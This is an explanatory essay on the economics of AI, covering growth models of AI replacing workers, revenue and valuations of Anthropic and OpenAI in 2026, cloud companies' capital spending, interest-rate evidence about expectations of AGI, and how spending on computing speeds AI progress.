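Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for RAND, estimated how much faster an economy might grow if AI could replace workers instead of only assisting them. In its Tool World, narrow AI systems make human workers and researchers more productive. In its Agent World, AI can do the work of both, and the number of AI agents grows with the supply of computing. Output in Agent World is

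*Y* = *K*^α × [*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]^(1 − α)

Here *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and ω is how many people each agent can replace. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is capital's share of output. In Tool World the term ω*N* disappears, so the labour force can grow only as fast as the population. Research raises *A* in both worlds, but AI researchers can join the human ones only in Agent World.

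Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges. On average, the economy grew by 5.8 per cent a year in Agent World and 2.0 per cent in Tool World, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. The median difference was smaller, at 2.6 points, because a few runs with explosive growth raised the average. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy.

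Much of this gap follows from the study's assumptions that every agent is at least as productive as a person and can substitute perfectly for people in any work, that developers have made agents safe, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political resistance. Sytsma presents the two worlds as the ends of a range, not as forecasts. The results depended most on an unknown, the number of agents a given amount of computing can support, which the study varied by a factor of 1,000. In about 2 per cent of the runs, agents were so inefficient or computing so scarce that Tool World grew faster.

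The results also suggest that partial automation captures little of the gain. Growth improved only slightly in runs where AI agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but where they made up at least 90 per cent, annual growth was more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the runs with the most agents were also those in which the random draws had made agents cheap or productive.

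Sytsma's model supports the claim that replacing people could be worth far more than helping them. It does not show that one general system would replace them, because the AI in Tool World is both narrow and assistive. A large collection of specialised services that took over whole jobs, as Drexler envisaged, could also produce Agent World's growth.

The developer also would not receive most of the gain. Sytsma estimates that having agents that can multiply themselves one year sooner is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP, or roughly $17 trillion for the United States. If the developer kept 2 per cent of that, the average share in Nordhaus's estimate, it would receive about $340 billion, which is still a large incentive if the assumptions hold.

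### What happened to specialised language models

The finance company Bloomberg provided an early test in March 2023, when it announced BloombergGPT, a language model trained on both financial and general text. *FinGPT* (2023), which describes a rival open project, put the cost of training BloombergGPT at $2.67 million. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but a bank only had to pay for its own usage.

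*Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT, GPT-4 and smaller models that other researchers had trained for one financial task each. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for that task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88 | 75 | 87 |
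| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86 | 82 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 57 | 61 | 83 |
| Answering a series of questions about company finances | 76 | 43 | 61 |

GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Single-task models did better against GPT-4, and two of them beat it easily. But the method that scored 83 at finding names had been trained on documents very similar to the ones in the test. When it was trained on text outside finance, it scored 17.

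BloombergGPT, which was meant to be broad within a single industry, performed worse than both broader and narrower models. It was also likely to go out of date quickly as markets changed, and *FinGPT* notes that retraining it would be costly. The comparison cannot separate the effects of breadth and size, since GPT-4 was probably much larger. But breadth and size go together in the market, because a developer needs many kinds of customers to recover the cost of a very large model.

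The result in medicine was similar but closer. Microsoft researchers reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did better on tests of medical knowledge than Med-PaLM, a Google model adapted for medicine. Google's second version, Med-PaLM 2, narrowly beat GPT-4. Air Street Press replies that passing an exam does not make a model reliable in a clinic, and that Google's team had also had people evaluate its model in detail and done adversarial testing. This is a good reason to test and adapt a model before using it on patients, but a weaker reason to train a separate medical model from scratch, since a company can put an adapted general model through the same checks.

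### What firms bought in 2025 and 2026

Better evidence about buyers comes from their usage. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of language models. They found that no single model dominated across all uses and that customers varied widely in the level of capability they wanted. They also found that more firms had begun to use several models, but most still concentrated their use on one.

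Price mattered less than we would expect if buyers simply chose the cheapest adequate tool. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, but Demirer and colleagues found that open models consistently accounted for less than 30 per cent of the tokens customers used. Buyers may have been paying for reliability, security or familiarity, which intelligence scores don't measure.

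As prices fell, many firms also moved to better models instead of keeping the savings. In a later version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 at the end of the year. If most customers had already found an adequate tool, they would have had little reason to upgrade.

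Almost all the models on such marketplaces are general language models, so the variety among them mostly shows that different general models suit different uses. The figures don't include, for example, a small fraud detector that a company runs on its own computers. The data therefore show that buyers of general models want better ones, but not what share of all AI work goes to narrow systems.

There is a strong case for using small models inside AI agents. Agent software divides a job into many separate requests to a language model, and many of these are repetitive, such as filling in the same kind of form. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that small models are good enough for many such requests and more economical. According to their figures, cited in *Exstill* (2026), a technical report on a processor for language models, a model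 with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the large-model requests in three open agent systems. The 40 to 70 per cent is an estimate of what developers could replace, and does not show how much they have replaced.

Even advocates of small models would use a general one for some tasks. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends a small model as the default and a large one for the hardest cases, such as judgements that affect safety. The small models that *Exstill* describes also do narrow jobs in support of a larger model. One screens messages by assigning them to fixed categories, and another predicts the large model's next few words to speed it up. This is close to the mixture in the cost example, with separate systems for the most frequent steps and a general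 system for the rest.

A rough calculation shows how this division could affect revenue from general models. Suppose every request to a large model costs the same, and a customer moves 70 per cent of them to a small model that costs one-twentieth as much. The customer's bill falls from $100 to $33.50, of which $30 still goes to the large model's developer. The developer therefore loses most of its revenue from that customer, unless the lower cost leads the customer to run more jobs. Demirer and colleagues estimate that in the short run a 1 per cent fall in price raises use by slightly more than 1 per cent. If that held for a change this large, the customer would run about three times as many jobs, and the developer would keep about 90 per cent of its earlier revenue. It would then still have a reason to build large models, even though small models did most of the steps.

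### Did buyers ask for generality?

Buyers did not ask for general language models before they existed. Companies had usually built language software one task at a time, often paying people to label thousands of examples for each task. OpenAI instead trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web. This text needed no labels, and to predict it well, a model had to learn something about translation, programming, law and many other subjects. GPT-3 was general largely because the cheapest large source of training material covered so many subjects.

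*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) shows how such a by-product can become profitable. In its model, the price that customers will pay for tokens is

*p* = ω*f*(*q*) − δ*t*

where *t* is the number of tokens sold and *q* is the quality of the model, measured by how well it predicts text. The function *f* rises with quality, ω sets how strongly quality affects the price, and δ sets how quickly the price falls as the developer sells more. Demand rises with quality because better predictors can do a wider range of tasks. A developer in this model does not need to want generality. It improves its predictions to earn more, and the product becomes more general as a result. The theory assumes this link between prediction and demand on the basis of earlier research and does not test it.

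Generality was only partly a by-product. The aims of OpenAI's and DeepMind's founders help to explain why the two companies pursued broad methods, and the training method made breadth cheap to produce. Carlsmith's example of flammable tables fits the customers' part fairly well, because they paid for general systems even though few of them had wanted generality in advance.

Generality that arises this way will last only while broad training remains the cheapest way to do the work. The weak office scores of late 2026 suggest that predicting text has not been enough to make AI reliable at ordinary work. Developers also train models by having them practise particular kinds of task and rewarding success. If what a model learns on common tasks carries over to rare ones, companies that sell to the largest markets will keep producing more general systems, even without aiming to. If each kind of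 office task needs its own practice and testing, developers will have to pay for each one separately. They would then automate the common tasks first and might never find many of the rare ones worth automating.

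## What are customers and investors paying for in 2026?

News about AI spending often mixes up three very different amounts: what users pay for AI products, what cloud companies spend on data centres and chips, and what investors expect AI companies to earn in future. Only the first is money from people who have already decided that AI is worth its price. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two largest companies whose main business is selling AI models, together take in about $110 billion a year. Nine large cloud companies are spending almost nine times as much on long-lived assets. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking valuations totalling more than $2.6 trillion.

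### What users buy

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from the prospectus it had to file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) puts its revenue from July to September 2026 at $16.96 billion. OpenAI, which is still private, told investors in November that it had taken in $10 billion in the same three months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports OpenAI's operating loss.

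| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | about $10.9 billion |
| Valuation sought in November | $1.4 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The companies count revenue differently, so the table is a better guide to growth than to relative size. Investors who applied Anthropic's methods to OpenAI's statements overestimated that company's annualized revenue by about $20 billion, as Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but most of that was an accounting adjustment to the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

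Businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and now more than half of OpenAI's. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes OpenAI's shift toward business revenue to agents that write software, along with a new model and a product called ChatGPT Work. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. Few companies would increase their spending that much on something that did not work, though some are no doubt still experimenting.

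These sales are weaker evidence of demand for general AI. Programmers can check code by running it, and AI is much better at such work than at the office tasks on which it still scores poorly. Some of the demand also comes from other AI developers, who buy Claude's outputs to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit this and has not disclosed how much revenue it brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

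Revenue growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's quarterly results were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. This could mean that the market for coding agents is filling up, or only that customers are waiting for the next product.

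Forecasts of demand have been too low as well as too high. In October 2025 Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). Its annualised third-quarter sales were $68 billion.

### What cloud companies spend

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. On 14 October 2026 the market researcher TrendForce estimated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu would together spend $957 billion on such assets in 2026, 106 per cent more than in 2025. It expected the total to rise another 60 per cent in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The totals include some assets that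 have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Part of the increase pays for more expensive equipment rather than more equipment. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90 per cent in 2027 but shipments by only about 36 per cent, so the average server would cost roughly 40 per cent more. Some of that difference is because newer servers are more powerful, but TrendForce also points to shortages, especially of memory chips.

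Financial analysts have badly underestimated the spending. They raised their estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle in the 2027 financial year by an average of 183 per cent, compared with an average revision of 33 per cent over the past decade, according to a Barron's analysis carried by Mint (2026). Their figure for Alphabet went from $82 billion to $301 billion. Forecasts of a slowdown therefore deserve some caution. Goldman Sachs strategists, for example, expect the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure to grow by 54 per cent in 2027 and only 12 per cent in 2028, according to Al Bayan (2026).

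### Can sales pay for it?

The same Goldman Sachs strategists estimated that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the cloud companies to earn strong returns. A rough calculation shows how the figure could be that high. If data centres and chips last five years on average and their owners want a 10 per cent annual return, each $100 billion of capital expenditure has to bring in about $26 billion a year after running costs. The capital expenditure in TrendForce's totals for 2026 and 2027 would then have to bring in about $650 billion a year. Users' spending would also have to cover electricity, staff and the profits of the companies selling the applications.

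Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales are about a ninth of $1 trillion. Customers also buy AI from Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies, so total AI sales are closer to $1 trillion, but they would still have to grow several times over to reach it.

The cloud companies' capital expenditure now exceeds the cash their operations generate, according to Goldman Sachs. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027. S&P does not project a recovery until 2029, and even that assumes that revenue accelerates in 2028. To cover the difference, the companies are issuing bonds and shares, signing leases and setting up separate companies to hold some of the assets. AI spending is harder to absorb than it was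 in 2018, when DeepMind's losses were tiny compared with Alphabet's revenue.

Some suppliers also fund their own customers. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic by mid-2025, and Anthropic runs on Amazon's servers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI?* (2025). Google also both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer spends it all renting that company's servers, the cloud company can report $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything.

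Anthropic has largely outgrown this problem in its current business, since its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion exceeded the $10 billion it spent on computing and infrastructure. Its future obligations are more worrying, because it has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases through 2045, nearly all for computing. Spread evenly, that would be about $47 billion a year, not much more than its current rate of about $40 billion. But Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes from a full reading of the original prospectus that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, which suggests that much of the spending comes early. If Anthropic fell short, Amazon and Google could lose money both as investors and as suppliers.

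Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks people exaggerate the danger. She told Barron's that the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows people will pay for AI, and that these developers are the cloud companies' customers. Her argument is stronger for the data centres already in use than for those planned for 2027 and 2028, which need customers who have not yet appeared.

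The Bank of England was more concerned, warning in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It described the financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which makes problems in one area more likely to spread. How a fall in investment would affect AI research is a separate question from whether lenders would lose money.

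### What has happened to productivity?

If AI were already doing a large share of people's work, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier in American businesses outside farming, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Overshoot, Matthew Klein's economics newsletter, has described recent productivity growth as only slightly above its 2004–2019 trend, and the excitement as based more on expectations than on the data. In Sytsma's simulations of an economy where AI agents can replace workers, output grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year.

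The sales figures are compatible with ordinary productivity growth. The $110 billion a year that customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI is about a third of one per cent of American GDP, and some of it comes from abroad. Even if customers gained $2 of output for every dollar they spent, the net benefit would be too small to detect in national statistics. The productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI is not yet replacing labour on a large scale, but they do little to help predict whether it soon will.

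### What would justify the valuations?

A company can be worth more than $1 trillion without anyone expecting it to build AGI. Suppose investors who buy Anthropic at $1.4 trillion want to earn 10 per cent a year. The company then has to be worth about $2.25 trillion in five years. If its shares sell for 25 times its annual profit at that point, it needs a profit of $90 billion. With a profit of 30 cents on every dollar of sales, that requires revenue of $300 billion a year.

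That is about 4.4 times Anthropic's rate in the third quarter. The company would reach it within about a year if it kept growing at 47 per cent a quarter, or in just under three years if it added $5.4 billion to its revenue each quarter. It would also have to roughly double its profit margin, since its adjusted operating margin was about 15 per cent in the third quarter. Some analysts think even this is far-fetched, and the research firm New Constructs valued the company at $150 billion.

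$300 billion is only about 2 per cent of the roughly $15 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and benefits, and Anthropic sells to the whole world. Anthropic could earn that much with AI that did much of the world's programming and a modest amount of other office work. If investors were confident that Anthropic would soon own a system able to do most cognitive work, and would keep a good part of the gains, they would consider $1.4 trillion a low price for the company.

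The valuation could therefore reflect likely great success as a software company, a small chance of an enormous profit from AGI, or a large chance of AGI whose gains go mostly to competitors and customers. We cannot tell which from share prices alone. The prospect of extreme outcomes also has an ambiguous effect on share prices, because an AI that killed everyone would make shares worthless. For both reasons, some economists have looked at interest rates instead.

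### The interest-rate test

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If enough people expect this, interest rates have to rise until somebody is willing to lend. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this reasoning to work out whether investors expect AI to transform the economy.

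Consider a person deciding whether to spend a dollar today or lend it for a year at a real interest rate *r*, meaning the rate after inflation. An extra dollar matters less to people who already consume a lot. Suppose its value to someone whose consumption is *C* is *C*^(−θ), where θ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. People are also impatient, and mark down next year's enjoyment by a percentage ρ. Spending and lending are equally attractive when

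*C*₀^(−θ) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 + ρ)] × *C*₁^(−θ)

where *C*₀ is consumption this year and *C*₁ consumption next year. If consumption grows at a rate *g*, then *C*₁ = (1 + *g*)*C*₀, and the condition becomes 1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)^θ. This is approximately

*r* = ρ + θ*g*

With ρ = 1 per cent and θ = 1, expected growth of 2 per cent a year gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 20 per cent gives 21 per cent. Chow and colleagues put economists' estimates of θ at about 0.5 to 5. Even at 0.5, expected growth of 20 per cent would give an interest rate of 11 per cent.

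Fear of AI should also raise interest rates. People who think there is a 5 per cent chance each year that AI will kill everyone have less reason to save, which adds about 5 percentage points to ρ. The test therefore cannot distinguish hope of faster growth from fear of extinction, but because both raise rates, they cannot cancel out as they might in share prices. Using data on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues also found that real rates were generally higher when people expected faster growth.

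Actual rates are far below these levels. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75 per cent on 31 March 2026. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. Klein points out that real rates also rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, and from a meaningfully higher starting point. Halperin concluded that markets do not have much confidence that growth will reach around 30 per cent a year in the next few decades.

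If investors thought a boom possible but unlikely, long-term interest rates would rise only slightly. Say the economy ordinarily grows by 2 per cent a year for 30 years, but in a boom grows by 2 per cent a year for 20 years and then by 20 per cent a year for 10. With ρ = 1 per cent and θ = 1, the right to receive $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today in the ordinary case. It is worth 7 cents in the boom, because people will then be so rich that they hardly need the dollar. Investors who are unsure will pay an average of the two, weighted by their chances. If they see a 10 per cent chance of a boom, they will pay 37 cents, which implies an interest rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the ordinary case.

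| Chance investors give the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth would raise the rate by only 0.3 percentage points, which we could not distinguish from the effect of government borrowing or a change in monetary policy. The low rates are good evidence that bond investors, as a group, do not think explosive growth is likely, but poor evidence that they rule it out.

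The test also concerns growth rather than AGI itself. An AI able to do most cognitive work might raise growth much less than Chow and colleagues assume if physical work, regulation or slow adoption held the economy back. Halperin thinks AI companies could keep growing very fast while the whole economy only resembled that of the late 1990s. He also thinks even 5 per cent growth would be hard to infer from interest rates.

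### What bonds do when a new model comes out

The level of interest rates depends on many things besides AI, so Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how rates changed around AI model releases. They took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked the yields of US government bonds (the annual return to someone who buys at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after. They started before the release because some outsiders see a model before the public does. To judge whether the changes were larger than chance would produce, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

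Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. After a correction for testing many bonds, the result was statistically significant in a shorter window of 15 days on each side (*p* = 0.04) but not in the longer window (*p* = 0.13).

Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts of the date of AGI on the website Metaculus to check whether each release was good news about AI progress. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the forecast date moved closer. The changes around the other 13 were small.

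The simple formula predicts the opposite if AI progress makes people expect faster growth. Taken literally, the formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Neither seems a natural reaction to learning that AGI is closer.

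Economists have proposed other explanations. Shareholders might collect most of the gains from AI, while people who buy safe bonds expect to lose income and so save more. In Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, AGI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent and the risk-free interest rate still falls almost to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* sets out a suggestion by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron that faster productivity growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

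Other assumptions imply higher rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete for wealth because they expect it to determine how much AI labour they control when AI arrives. In this model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent without that competition. If economists cannot agree on whether expecting AGI should raise or lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence about AGI than Chow and colleagues hoped.

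The pattern may also depend on which models are in the sample. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined 47 releases, 23 of them open models that anyone can download. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases but rose by about as much around open ones, and the average effect was close to zero. AGI forecasts moved similarly around both kinds, so the bond movements are hard to explain as a reaction to progress alone. But Andrews and Farboodi report that their results were similar after they added Meta and DeepSeek, which also release open models, so the question remains unsettled.

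Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in these estimates over the three-day periods around AI news and found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. On this evidence, news about AI does not explain the rise.

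A Reuters column takes the contrary view that long-term yields may be rising because bond investors are adjusting to the latest AI spending plans. This could be true even if no bond investor believed in AGI. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which raises interest rates whether or not the data centres prove worthwhile.

### Is the spending a forecast?

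The people most convinced that AGI is near may have little influence on bond prices. Pension funds, insurers and central banks hold government bonds for reasons unrelated to AI. A trader who expected AGI by 2030 could bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before other traders agreed, and would have little use for the winnings if AGI brought extinction or unlimited abundance. Buying shares in AI companies is a more direct bet. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish accepted that interest rates might be low because markets were radically underestimating AI, rather than because AI was far off.

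If bonds mostly reflect the views of people who rarely think about AGI, the people paying for data centres may be a better guide. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the forecasting evidence with real predictive value, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 study in which Wachter and Wachter infer from technology companies' capital expenditure and industry forecasts that expectations of economic growth are high, though very uncertain.

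A company can also invest because it fears its rivals. Suppose a cloud company thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that demand for AI will be very large. New data centres would cost it $200 billion. They would be worth $600 billion if demand is that large and $50 billion if it is not. Their average value is $160 billion, so the company expects to lose $40 billion by building them. But suppose its rivals are building anyway, and that if demand is large they will take $300 billion of its existing business unless it builds too. It then expects to lose $60 billion by not building, so it does better to build, even though it expects the data centres to lose money.

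An outsider who saw only the $200 billion might conclude that the company was confident. If every cloud company reasoned this way, their combined spending would look like a consensus that demand will be very large, even though each had put the chance at one in five. Shareholders seem aware of the problem. Alphabet's shares fell 7 per cent the day after it raised its planned spending for 2026 to as much as $205 billion.

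Forecasting AGI from spending can also be circular. Cloud companies build data centres partly because developers such as Anthropic have promised to rent them. Developers can make those promises because investors expect their revenue to keep growing, and those investors may see the new data centres as evidence of future growth. A forecaster who treats the contracts, valuations and data centres as separate signs that AGI is near may be counting the same belief three times. If the forecast then persuades more people to invest, later forecasters will have more spending to cite.

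Sales to outside customers are the best check on whether the AI boom rests on real demand, because a bank that pays for a coding agent gains nothing from other people's faith in AGI. These sales have grown fast enough to show that it does. They do not show that customers expect AGI or would pay for the additional research needed to reach it. However, investors' spending can bring AGI closer even if they are wrong about it, because the data centres they pay for can also train better models.

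## How much faster does money make AI progress?

To turn an extra $10 billion into progress, a developer has to rent or buy chips, pay for the buildings and electricity they need, and hire researchers. The researchers use the chips for large training runs, which produce the models the company sells, and for experiments, which are mostly smaller runs that test an idea. Some experiments lead to better algorithms for training and running models, so the company can get more ability out of the same number of chips.

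Experiments use more computing than the training runs that produce finished models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adopts an estimate that training accounts for only about a tenth of a developer's research computing. Money therefore pays for better algorithms as well as larger models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post about the leading AI companies, guesses that 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs and more data.

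Some of the money never gets that far, because extra spending partly just raises the price of scarce chips.

### How fast each part is growing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives these rates:

| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
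| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49-fold |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |

The first three figures are consistent, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and better chips account for the rest.

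Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about 3.5-fold each year, close to an earlier estimate by researchers at Epoch AI. But their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much training compute as today's largest models. The number is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If spending on training grows by a factor *s* each year and price-performance by a factor *p*, the time this takes in years is

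*n* = ln 1,000 / ln(*s* × *p*)

With *p* at its current rate of 1.49, the answer depends heavily on spending.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years until training compute is 1,000 times as large |
|---|---|
| 3.5-fold (current rate) | 4.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.3 |
| 1.5-fold | 8.6 |
| None | 17.3 |

Progress would slow sharply if spending merely stopped growing. But sustaining the current rate of growth would soon become extremely expensive. After 4.2 years, a training run would cost about 190 times as much as today. If one now costs $1 billion, it would then cost $190 billion, about a fifth of what the nine large cloud companies are investing in 2026.

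The supply of chips may also slow the growth of training compute. Training compute is growing 5-fold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold. Developers can sustain this difference for a while by training for longer or using a larger share of the world's chips for a single model. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, the 1,000-fold increase would take about 7.5 years.

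This example's largest omission is algorithmic progress. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, developers can reach the same ability with much less than 1,000 times the computing power. The effect of money then depends on whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate if spending stopped growing.

| Assumption about algorithms | Years if spending grows 3.5-fold | Years if spending is flat |
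|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| 3.5-fold a year, whatever happens to computing | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 3.5-fold a year now, but slowing in proportion to the growth of computing | 2.4 | 9.9 |

Flat spending would delay progress by less than two years in the middle row and more than seven in the bottom row. The two rows differ only in whether researchers need ever more computing power to find better algorithms, and most disagreement about how much money matters is about the same question.

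The example also leaves out the cost of running a trained model, the supply of training data, and the possibility that no amount of training with present methods would be enough.

### What researchers think money contributed

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers in its surveys how funding affects AI progress. It asked them to estimate how much less progress there would have been if AI research had received half as much funding over the previous decade. It asked similar questions about researchers' effort, training data and algorithmic ideas. For hardware, it asked them to imagine that the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. Respondents generally thought each of these inputs had mattered a good deal.

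Each answer to the funding question implies a relationship between money and progress. Someone who says that half the funding would have brought 50 per cent less progress thinks progress is proportional to funding. Someone who says 30 per cent less thinks doubling the funding would speed up progress by only about 43 per cent.

These surveys are weak evidence about the present. The respondents were judging a hypothetical decade, and their answers about funding, hardware and researchers overlap because funding pays for the other two. They were also thinking mostly of years when AI research was cheap, and doubling a budget of $10 million has different effects from doubling one of $10 billion.

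### What happens to forecasts when computing grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues tried to work out the relationship from data, using a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which AI agents succeed in half their attempts. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months, while the computing developers used for research also grew at a steady rate.

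Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

In the first, *Y* is the task length, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of algorithms. In the second, which describes how fast algorithms improve, *E* is the computing that researchers use for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better. After a while, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If ideas keep getting harder to find, algorithms improve steadily only while the computing for experiments keeps growing.

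Steady growth in both task length and computing then implies that *F* is a power law, so a given percentage increase in *A* × *C* always has the same percentage effect on task length. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of computing, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of task length.

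To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the length of the tasks the models could complete rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. With ten times the compute, models could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the highest levels of compute, and two families are a small sample.

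They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows after about 2028. This pushes back the projected date when AI can first complete one-month software tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress comes after the slowdown. If the levelling off is real, the delays are longer still, and even one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two.

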